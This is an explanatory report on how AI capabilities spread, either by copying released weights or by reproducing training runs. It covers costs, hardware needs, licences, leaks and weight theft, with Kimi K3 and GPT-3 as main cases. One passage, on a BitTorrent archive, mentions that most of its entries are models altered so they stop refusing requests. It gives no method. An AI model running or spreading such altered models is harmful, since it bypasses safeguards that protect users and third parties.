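# Copying Released AI Models and Reproducing Their Training: Two Ways AI Capabilities Spread

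## What is the difference between copying a model and reproducing it?

Copying and reproduction are the two ways an actor, such as a company, a government or a lone programmer, can acquire an AI capability that someone else developed first. An actor copies a model by obtaining its files, and reproduces it by training its own model that can do the same things. Both are forms of diffusion, which here means the spread of access to a capability from one actor to another. Economists also use the word for the adoption of a technology across an economy. Copying can take hours, while reproduction usually takes months or years and costs far more, so it is hard to judge a forecast that a capability will "spread quickly" without knowing which one the forecaster means.

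### Weights and the price of the first copy

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples, and repeats this over enormous amounts of text, images or audio. The first phase, pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then adjusts the same weights further to improve the model's reasoning, tool use and conversation, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights. The computer passes a user's input through the network to produce an output.

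All that work produces a set of files. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At a reduced precision of one byte per weight, they take up 405 gigabytes, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in a little under an hour. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). At one byte each, they would take about six hours to transfer over the same connection.

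Developing a model costs far more than copying its files. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated development costs for a few well-known models, counting the chips for the final training run, the chips for supporting experiments, and research staff pay.

Developers can spend more on compute for the experiments than for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs behind released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. This estimate covers one company in one year, but if it is roughly typical, developers spend most of their compute money finding out which training run to do.

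Someone who copies the weights gets the benefit of that search without paying for it or for the final training run. Someone who reproduces the model has to pay for at least one successful run, plus whatever parts of the search they can't learn from others. Epoch AI concludes that a competitor who finds out what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. That makes reproduction cheaper than invention, but still far more expensive than downloading the weights.

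### What the recipient must already have

Anyone copying a model needs somewhere to store the files, hardware that can run the model, and someone who can set it up. They also need a little more than the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Someone who stole only the weights would presumably have some work to do before they could use them.

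The hardware is the main expense. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that running Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per weight takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly $25,000 each, these cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original precision of two bytes per weight, the chips cost at least $300,000. Renting machines from a cloud provider avoids the upfront cost. Because of these costs, Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, meaning that a developer has made a component available, from access, meaning that a given person can use it. Even when a model is free to download, most of the people who download it may be unable to afford to run it.

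Reproducing a model requires everything that copying it requires, plus much more compute, a large and well-prepared dataset, knowledge of training methods that work at that scale, and staff who have done something similar before. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier (2022) studied GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in May 2020, and eight similar models. He thought that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run such a model on their own setup. He was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3's publication, only companies with more than $10 million in capital and machine learning research among their main activities had publicly developed one, either alone or with a university or state body.

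### Cottier's vocabulary

Much of the terminology comes from the same study. Cottier uses "artifact" to mean any product of AI research and development, such as a trained model, a dataset, a piece of training code or an algorithmic insight. Diffusion happens when an actor acquires an artifact, and a mechanism is how the actor acquires it. He studied four mechanisms and named some others that he did not study.

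| Mechanism | What happens | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The original authors make the artifact public, or somebody does so with their permission | Copying, if the artifact is the weights |
| Replication | An actor trains a model from random starting weights, with an identical architecture, and comes within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks | Reproduction, in its exact form |
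| Incremental research | Researchers make a relatively small change to an existing method and get a comparable or better artifact | Reproduction, by a changed recipe |
| Multiple discovery | Two actors arrive independently at the same idea or result | Reproduction, with little or nothing passing between the actors |
| Leaks, espionage, extortion (not studied) | An actor obtains the artifact without the owner's free consent | Copying, if the artifact is the weights |

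Cottier's mechanisms don't map perfectly onto the two channels, because open publication can support either one, depending on what is published. Publishing weights lets other people copy a model, while publishing a paper, a dataset or training code only makes the model easier to reproduce. Cottier calls this second effect a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of artifacts related to a model makes it easier for the model itself to spread. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 supported both channels, since, according to Xinhua, the company published the weights, a technical report and key infrastructure from the training run on the same day.

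Multiple discovery occurs when two laboratories find the same method independently. The number of actors with the capability goes up, although neither laboratory took anything from the other and secrecy at one of them would have made no difference. Cottier included it for this reason, as a check on how much a decision to publish changes. For GPT-3, he guessed that other developers would have needed about six more months without the published papers, with a 90% interval of one to eighteen months.

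He left out leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered up to then. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues still knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. That is some evidence that theft has been rare, though a skillful theft would leave little to document.

The two channels also interact, because one developer that reproduces a model and publishes the weights can let many others copy it. Before May 2022, most developers of GPT-3-like models had built them through incremental research, and none had made their weights widely accessible. Then Meta replicated GPT-3 as OPT-175B and let approved researchers download the weights. Cottier estimates that more actors soon had direct access to those weights than had ever developed such a model themselves.

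### Exact replication and matching a capability

Cottier counts a model as a replication if it has the same architecture as the original, is trained from scratch, and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B only just met the last condition, because its accuracy was on average about 2% below GPT-3's across the 14 benchmarks on which both models had scores. Cottier admits that the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. He says he chose it partly because Meta's own paper called the two models comparable, which makes the test slightly circular.

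The condition on the recipe matters more for measuring how fast capabilities spread. Google's laboratory DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after GPT-3's publication, whereas the first successful exact replication took 23 months. Counting only exact replications would therefore overstate how long GPT-3's abilities stayed with OpenAI by more than a year. Strong laboratories have little reason to follow a rival's recipe exactly when they could use the same compute to train a better model, so exact replications will tend to be late and few even when many laboratories are able to produce them.

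For most purposes, reproduction should mean matching the capability with any training recipe that works. This wider definition is less precise. It is fairly clear when an exact replication is complete, but whether a model "can do the same things" depends on which things people test, and two models can score the same on a set of benchmarks while differing on work the benchmarks leave out.

### What the recipient ends up with

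A copied model doesn't change unless its holder changes it. The holder can adapt it freely and run it without depending on an outside company for as long as the hardware lasts. Nobody can take it back. A hosting site can remove the files, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but people who have already downloaded them can keep them or post them elsewhere.

Someone who holds a copy of a model usually lacks the means to make it, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama releases, for example, include code for running the model but not for training it. A copier who wants a better model therefore has to wait for somebody to publish one. Those who downloaded Kimi K3 in July 2026 got their next upgrade from Moonshot in November, when the company put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot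 AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). If Moonshot had not released that model, their copies of K3 would still have worked but would have become increasingly outdated.

Like a copier, an actor that successfully reproduces a model ends up with a model, but it also has a working codebase, a prepared dataset and a team that has debugged a large training run. It can reuse most of this for its next model. It may still fall behind if the next run needs more compute than it can get, but it no longer depends on another developer's decision to publish. A copier and a reproducer with equally good models today can therefore be in quite different positions a year later.

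Most people who use AI neither copy a model nor reproduce one, but use a model that runs on somebody else's computers, either for free or for a fee. The customer sends text and gets text back, and the weights never leave the provider. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI stores, hosts and maintains, and which nobody outside the company can host. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the service without handing over the weights. Because customers need almost no hardware of their own, a service can make a capability available to far more people than a download can. But the provider sets the terms, and can change the model, raise the price or close the account.

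Within days, Kimi K3 went from a model that only Moonshot could run to one that others could copy. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot unveiled the model on July 17 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights came out on July 27, any organization with enough chips of its own could run K3, regardless of Moonshot's shortage.

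### Mixed cases

Many projects take some of their inputs from another developer's model and supply the rest themselves. Fine-tuning continues the training of existing weights on new material, so the actor copies most of the capability and trains only the addition. Harvey, an American legal AI company, built its model Tenet by fine-tuning Kimi K3, according to Wu Xiaoling's (2026) *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a Xinhua survey of foreign companies that build on Chinese models.

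Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer does its own training but uses capabilities that someone else paid to develop. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, used some distillation for its model Inkling. According to Wu, it trained its own weights on an architecture that largely follows the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, and started post-training with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models.

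## How fast does a copied model spread, and who can run it?

Other companies began selling access to their own copies of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, the same day Moonshot AI published its weights. K3 was the largest open-weight model at its release, and Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports scores close to those of the leading closed models on many benchmarks. Smaller models are easier to move and run, so K3 is a fairly demanding test of how fast a copied model can spread.

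### From upload to first use

The developer first uploads the model's files to a hosting site, usually Hugging Face. Moonshot's K3 was a small upload by the site's standards. The Next Web reports that users added 3,835 terabytes of models, datasets and other files in the seven days from July 27, and K3 was about 1/2,500 of that.

K3 stores most of its weights in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that precision, 2.8 trillion weights should take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual files come to 1,561 gigabytes, according to Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a cloud company's account of running the model the day after its release. The cloud company Runpod explains the difference: some parts of the network, including those that process images, use 16 bits per weight, which brings the average to about 4.5. The transfer time over a one-gigabit-per-second connection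 is then:

1,561 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second ≈ 12,500 seconds ≈ 3.5 hours

Data centers have much faster connections. Hyperstack downloaded a complete copy to each of four machines at once in about 32 minutes, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the company started the software. Together, these steps took about three-quarters of an hour, not counting the time its engineers spent setting up the machines and working out a configuration.

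That speed depended on software that other people had written in advance. K3's architecture differs from the usual design in several ways, and any program that runs it has to handle each one. The team behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, had to redesign how the program saves intermediate results for reuse. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) came out on the same day as the weights, and the team had previewed the work a week earlier. If a model with an unfamiliar architecture leaked without warning, the people who downloaded it would have to do this work themselves, and the first usable copies would probably take longer to appear.

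After a release, other people usually upload modified copies. Many of these are quantized, which means they store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Moonshot had already trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, which left little room to shrink it further. But Runpod mentions a much smaller version, at 594 gigabytes or about 1.7 bits per weight, from Unsloth, a company that compresses open models. That version would fit in the memory of eight Nvidia H100 chips with less than 50 gigabytes to spare. Compression this heavy usually makes a model less accurate, and Runpod doesn't say how much accuracy K3 loses.

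Most people will reach a copied model through a commercial host. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 on release day through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Unlike customers of a closed model, K3 customers can switch to another host if theirs raises its price or closes their account.

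The license affects this last step most. Moonshot AI lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute K3 for free. But a company that sells access to the model must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. That may help explain why most of the seven hosts matched Moonshot's price instead of undercutting it. Companies that use K3 only internally need no agreement, however large they are.

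### Fitting K3 into memory

The chips that run a model, called accelerators, need enough memory to hold all its weights at once. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of its network consists of separate blocks called experts. Each token passes through only 16 of the 896 experts and uses about 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion weights. This cuts the computation by a factor of about 27, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the next token may use different experts.

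| Accelerators | Total memory | Left after loading K3 | Rental per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 2,304 GB | about 740 GB | $71.92 at Runpod |
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 1,536 GB | 25 GB too little | – |
| 16 Nvidia B200 | 3,072 GB | about 1,510 GB | – |
| 16 Nvidia H200 | 2,256 GB | about 700 GB | – |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | about 2,720 GB | about 1,160 GB | $64 to $80 at Hyperstack |

An eight-chip B200 machine has only 25 gigabytes less memory than the model needs, so anyone using B200s needs two machines. Two machines with older H200 chips also work, and vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a page of tested configurations, lists that setup as verified.

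A model's official minimum hardware is a poor guide to who can run it. The vLLM team's launch post did not list the H100 as supported, but Hyperstack ran K3 on H100s with a different program called SGLang, at about the same hourly price as Runpod's newer machine. Twenty H100s would have enough memory for the weights, but Hyperstack had to use 32 because it split every layer of the network evenly across the chips, and K3's dimensions allow an even split among 16 or 32 chips but not 20.

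The memory left over also matters, because the model needs working space for each conversation. Runpod's eight-chip setup handles 16 requests at once, each up to 128,000 tokens long. Hyperstack says its cluster offered K3's full context window of one million tokens, the most text the model can consider at once, but the company's log shows working memory for only about 140,000 tokens, shared among all users. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for production use, eight times as many as the smallest setup that works.

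Storing weights at low precision greatly reduces the hardware needed to run a model. At two bytes per weight, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes, and the weights alone would fill 70 H100s. With four-bit storage and chips that have more memory, it fits on one eight-chip machine.

### What it costs to run a copy

In 2022 the nearest equivalent to K3 was BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3. Cottier estimated in a study for Rethink Priorities that running one copy of BLOOM for 24 hours would cost about $240 in compute and produce 150 million English words. Buying that many words from OpenAI's GPT-3 service would have cost about $4,000. The operator would have needed the equivalent of three months' work from one excellent computer science graduate with some training in language models.

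At Runpod's price, running K3 costs about $1,730 a day, or about $630,000 a year. The daily cost is seven times Cottier's figure for BLOOM, and K3 has 16 times as many weights. Buying the hardware takes more money upfront. At $25,000 per H100, the price Solaiman and colleagues used, 32 H100s would cost $800,000, before servers and electricity.

For light use, paying a commercial host is much cheaper than renting a machine. Runpod charges $71.92 an hour for its machine, enough to buy about 4.8 million tokens of K3's output at the usual $15 per million. To make renting worthwhile, a user would have to generate about 1,300 tokens per second around the clock, or somewhat fewer after counting the charge for input. A single conversation falls far short of that, since the best speed that vLLM reports for one user is 370 tokens per second, on 16 chips. Hosts can charge so little because they keep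 their machines busy with many customers at once. Cottier's BLOOM figure is low partly because it also assumes a machine that works all day.

Newer models also produce text that the user may never read. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Hyperstack asked it to introduce itself in one sentence, 109 of the 135 tokens it generated were reasoning. Cottier's cost per word for BLOOM includes no such overhead, so comparing the two models' prices per token understates how much the cost of a finished answer has risen. But K3 can do far more with each answer than BLOOM could.

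Cottier also estimated that the largest viable deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million in compute. That is about 20% of the cost of developing the model, with a 90% interval of 10% to 68%. He calls the estimate very rough, and it rests partly on a scenario in which a coding model makes a million software developers slightly more productive. He concluded that deployment is generally a much lower barrier than development, and that governments or companies trying to limit diffusion should focus on development.

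K3 mostly supports his view for small deployments. Sixty-four B300s, the minimum Moonshot recommends for production, would cost about $5 million a year at Runpod's hourly rate, while developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions. But 64 chips are far too few for a popular service. Moonshot had the weights from the start and still had to suspend new subscriptions, and a company that copied K3 to serve millions of people would face the same shortage of chips.

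Copying therefore removes the cost of training a model but not the cost of running it, which grows with use. An actor with the weights can get a few thousand answers almost at once, but needs a large supply of accelerators to run thousands of copies in parallel.

### Who the recipients are

Many people's idea of an open model comes from DeepSeek-R1. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr), most people who installed what they thought was R1 at home were running one of six smaller models, which DeepSeek had trained by distillation and released alongside it. These have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, while the full R1 has 671 billion. Apple's Mac mini, a small desktop computer, can run the versions with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

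Moonshot did not release such a family with K3. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) calculates that holding the weights alone would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and that the connections between them would be too slow for the model to be usable. It concludes that the release is really for cloud companies, model-hosting services, businesses and application developers.

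That seems right about who will own the hardware, but more people can run the model by renting. Runpod bills by the second and, in its guide, allows about an hour for downloading and starting K3. An individual with the necessary skills could start a private copy for less than $100 and keep it running for $72 an hour. A cloud company can refuse a customer, though, so a renter is less independent than someone who owns the chips.

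People who want to run a model on their own computers usually have to wait until somebody trains a small one that is good enough. Even when the original weights are free, the spread of a capability to these users depends on further training as well as copying. How long they wait depends on how quickly developers can achieve the same ability with fewer weights.

### Why a release cannot be undone

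A developer can get a published model taken off hosting sites, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Storing those copies is also cheap. Runpod charges about $100 a month for enough storage to hold K3, less than it costs to run the model for an hour and a half. Someone who can't afford to run K3 today can store it and wait for hardware prices to fall.

Some people now keep copies to guard against removal. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that distributes open models through BitTorrent, which lets users download files from one another instead of from a central site. At the end of November 2026, the archive's public catalogue had 33 entries, totaling about 936 gigabytes. Of these entries, 23 were models that someone had altered to stop them refusing requests. Members earn four times the normal credit for sharing a model when the archive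 has only one copy of it.

The archive is still small. Its entire catalogue takes up less space than K3, and 30 of its 33 entries belong to one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen. The original repositories were all still on Hugging Face on December 1, so nobody has yet needed the archive to recover a lost model. A BitTorrent download works only while somebody with a complete copy keeps sharing it. A similar site, Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, therefore overstates what BitTorrent can do when it advertises links "that can never be taken down". An obscure model, unlike a famous one, may have nobody sharing it, and could disappear when its author deletes it.

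Removing a model from the main hosting sites still has some effect. People who have not yet downloaded it have to look elsewhere, and their download may be much slower than Hyperstack's 32 minutes. It is also harder to confirm that a copy is genuine. PyTorchKR checked LibreAGI's files against the originals on Hugging Face and found that they all matched, but someone who downloads a file after the original is gone may have nothing trustworthy to compare it with. Tools that automatically fetch the model from its usual address also stop working. These obstacles discourage casual users and may slow down businesses that want a legal and reliable source, but they do little to stop a determined person and don't stop anyone who already has the files.

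So removal works best in the first hours, before many people have finished downloading, or for a model that few people want. Seven companies were selling access to K3 on the first day.

### Leaks and thefts

Copies can also spread without the developer's consent. The best-known case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and intended to share only with approved researchers. About a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a BitTorrent download of the model on the message board 4chan, and it spread through AI communities from there, according to the copy of The Verge's report on thevergetoday.pages.dev. From then on, the model was open-weight in practice. Meta had approved enough researchers that one of them, or someone close to them, could make the model available to everyone.

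The leak gave LLaMA to anyone with suitable hardware, whereas a private theft gives a model only to the thief, who has reasons not to share it. Publishing the weights would give the thief's rivals the same capability and alert the developer to the theft. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that selling access would probably not be profitable. He writes that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. He allows for an exception if the stolen model had not been publicly available before and was among the best for its price.

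A forecast should therefore treat theft and leaks differently. A theft gives the model to one more actor, which may matter a great deal if that actor is a government with plenty of accelerators, and outsiders may not learn of it for years. A leak is visible almost at once and makes the model available to everyone who can afford to run it. A theft can become a leak if the thief publishes the files or loses control of them.

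The report by Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of weights, but it covers events only up to December 2025. Two similar cases made news in 2026, though neither, as reported, involved weights. In the first, a court convicted a former Google engineer named Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he took more than two thousand pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology between about May 2022 and April 2023. Such documents would help a recipient build and train its own systems, so the case is more about reproduction than copying.

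The second case concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their computer security before a wider release. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that an unauthorized group had been using the model continuously since its release (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies had probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. His reasoning would also apply to LLaMA in 2023, but the group using Mythos relied on a service, so Anthropic could cut it off by closing the route it had found.

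## What does it take to reproduce a training run?

A developer that can't copy a model, or doesn't want to depend on whoever publishes the weights, has to train its own. This takes compute, data, methods and experienced engineers, some of which have been much scarcer than others. Although GPT-3 is very old for an AI model, it is a good case to start from because Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities estimated most of these inputs separately.

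### How others caught up with GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens of text. Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and usually approximate it as six operations per weight per token:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

DeepMind overtook GPT-3 with Gopher in December 2020, only seven months after GPT-3, but it had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, an author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Cottier thinks seven months was unusually fast and wouldn't generalize from it. Over the following year, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, and Inspur and Baidu in China announced models of roughly GPT-3's size. Google took about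 18 months to produce a better model, PaLM.

Meta's replication, OPT-175B, took 23 months to appear. Cottier's estimates for the two projects, with 90% intervals, are:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| Total compute cost | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
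| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

For the team sizes, he generally allows an error of 50% either way.

Meta's project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and the paper came out four months later. So roughly 16 of the 23 months had passed before Meta started. The delay depended more on when a capable company decided to replicate GPT-3 than on how long the work took.

Waiting also made the job cheaper. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, while Meta used the newer A100, which can be up to six times as efficient and cost about the same to rent when Cottier wrote. He considers this the main reason the final run became seven times cheaper.

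### Why the final run understates the cost

The total costs in the table are much less certain than the final-run costs. Cottier assumed that a project spends about three times as much on compute in total as on its final run, with a range of two to five. He based this on intuition and one expert's opinion. A researcher at an AI company told him that a team learning from scratch might spend ten times as much on investigation as on the final run, and that even an experienced team would almost certainly spend at least as much on preliminary work as on the final run.

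EleutherAI, an independent research collective, did better, using only about a third of the compute for its 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX-20B on preliminary work. Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that this was exceptional, since the team had already trained similar, smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky.

At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of research and development compute. Two Chinese companies that follow the leaders, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, also use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers evidently still need to experiment, even though they can see which approaches worked for the leaders.

 

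The $5.6 million widely quoted as the cost of DeepSeek-V3 covers only the chip-hours of the final training run and leaves out the earlier research and experiments. With Cottier's multiplier of two to five, the total would be $11 million to $28 million, and with OpenAI's 2024 ratio it would be about $56 million. These totals are not estimates of what DeepSeek spent, and they still leave out salaries and data. A newcomer that budgeted $5.6 million to match V3 would have to get almost everything right the first time.

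### Trading skill for money

Cottier ranks compute as the main obstacle to developing a GPT-3-like model and engineering expertise as the second. He estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries for an average project, with an interval of 3 to 81. He warns that salaries are a poor measure of how scarce skilled people are, because a project can fail for lack of a few engineers whose pay would have been a small part of the budget.

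The two inputs can partly replace each other. In Cottier's model, the compute that reaches the final run is:

final-run compute = (budget ÷ rental price per operation) × U ÷ (K × D)

U is utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. K is total compute as a multiple of the final run, so it rises with every experiment and failed attempt. D is the fraction of the normal rental price that the team pays. Cottier calls U ÷ (K × D) the talent factor. At 2022 rental prices for A100s, GPT-3's final run would have cost about $820,000 with perfect utilization, so a team with $1 million needed a talent factor of 0.82.

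| Compute budget | Talent factor needed | One way to reach it | Who could manage it, in Cottier's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1M | 0.82 | U = 50%, K = 2, D = 30% | Only top AI laboratories |
| $3M | 0.27 | U = 40%, K = 4, D = 35% | A startup with $10M in capital and four engineers, each with a year's experience of training billion-parameter models |
| $10M | 0.08 | U = 30%, K = 5, D = 63% | Four people with two years of such experience between them |

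Elsewhere in the study he estimates that, with a budget of about $2 million (interval $0.5 million to $5 million), only the top three to seven laboratories could succeed. He is 70% confident that the model is broadly right, give or take a factor of two.

"Talent factor" is a slightly misleading name, because part of it reflects capital more than skill. Between the top and bottom rows, utilization differs by a factor of 1.7, the allowance for experiments and failures by 2.5, and the price of compute by 2.1. The difference in price comes largely from owning chips. EleutherAI's small team reached 38% utilization, moderately below the 50% or so that Google achieved with PaLM, so experience may save more money by preventing failed runs than by raising utilization.

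The people in the bottom row are also unlikely to have $10 million. Some teams got their compute from sponsors instead. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI its compute for free, partly to test its own hardware, and French research agencies provided about €3 million of compute for BLOOM.

### Data, methods and the diffusion cascade

Cottier did not find data or ideas to be significant bottlenecks. He estimates that producing GPT-3's unprocessed dataset cost about $660,000, a small fraction of the spending on compute. Most of the important ideas became public.

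In a March 2022 paper, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier calculated from their results that a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would match GPT-3's predicted accuracy at guessing text. Training it would take about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train GPT-3. Any developer that read the paper could reduce its compute in the same way.

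Software spread in a similar way. OpenAI did not release the tools it used to train GPT-3, so other developers had to work out how to divide such a large model among many chips. In April 2021, researchers published a method for doing this across thousands of chips, along with code in Nvidia's open-source library Megatron-LM. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM project all built on that library. Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, found the library frustrating to use and extend but "really fast".

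This is an example of the diffusion cascade. Each released dataset, training library or smaller model left the next team with less to do, even though none of them was GPT-3 itself. A developer that wants to prevent reproduction therefore has to protect more than its weights, and it can't stop other people from producing and releasing what it withholds.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier attributes their delay to not appreciating how useful a GPT-3-like model would be and how predictably larger models improved. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important accelerating factor, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source tools. A company can hardly keep this kind of information secret while selling access to the model.

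Information about training methods is probably harder to get now. The research nonprofit METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's stated aim was to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the top developers would become more closed.

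### Inability or lack of interest?

A list of groups that reproduced GPT-3 can omit groups that were able to but didn't. EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 and stopped at 20 billion parameters. Cottier counts this as an unsuccessful attempt and concludes that the group wasn't capable of replicating GPT-3 before February 2022. The objection is that EleutherAI could have continued but chose not to.

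GPT-NeoX-20B used about 30% of GPT-3's training compute, and its developers had working code and decent hardware utilization. They mainly lacked chip time. Matching GPT-3's compute would have taken about two more months for every month they had used, and whether they could get that time depended on their sponsor, CoreWeave. If CoreWeave would have agreed, reproducing GPT-3's training run was easier than the record suggests. After DeepMind published its results on model size, training a 175-billion-parameter model with GPT-3's recipe was a poor use of compute.

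Google is a clearer case of a laboratory that was able to reproduce GPT-3 but had little interest in doing so. Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources to make a GPT-3 equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that she didn't know whether it would have been a priority. The date of a first reproduction is therefore only an upper bound on when somebody became able to do it. If the capability becomes more valuable, the next reproduction could come much sooner, even if chips and skills stay the same.

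### Later reproductions

Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, academics had built a similar but less accurate system called RoseTTAFold. They knew AlphaFold 2's broad design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published in July 2021, on the same day the academics published RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI estimates from a chart that RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% on a measure of how well the predicted shapes match the real ones. This gap is substantial enough that it would be generous to say the academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2.

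Compute was a much smaller obstacle here. The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 V100 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. It estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about twice as much, still only about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. A university group with good ideas could therefore compete, which it could not have done with GPT-3.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread among companies that already had plenty of chips. Several laboratories followed within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. It also reports a rumor that Anthropic reimplemented the idea within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 before announcing it, so the true delays were longer than the public dates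 suggest.

Retraining an old model is cheaper still. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 for a week in 2019. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with a 3.04-hour run that cost about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). A GitLink copy of the leaderboard for his project, nanochat, lists a time of 2.02 hours by March 4. The software company Apidog reports a later record of 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at Karpathy's hourly rate.

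Switching to a public Nvidia dataset produced the March record, which cut the previous time by more than a quarter. Cheap text was easy to find even in 2020, but a well-chosen mixture of training text can evidently save a lot of compute.

The $40 is another final-run cost, which excludes the attempts that went into finding a faster recipe. A related contest to train a 124-million-parameter model gives some idea of the effort involved. METR (2026) counts 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR also cautions that training at this size probably looks very different from what matters above 100 billion parameters. GPT-2's low cost is therefore weak evidence about the cost of reproducing a current model.

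### What fully open projects supply

A few projects publish the training data and code that most developers of open-weight models withhold. With *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh and colleagues (2025) released all the training and evaluation code, datasets, checkpoints and logs for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The release of the successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), includes every stage, checkpoint, datapoint and dependency used to build it.

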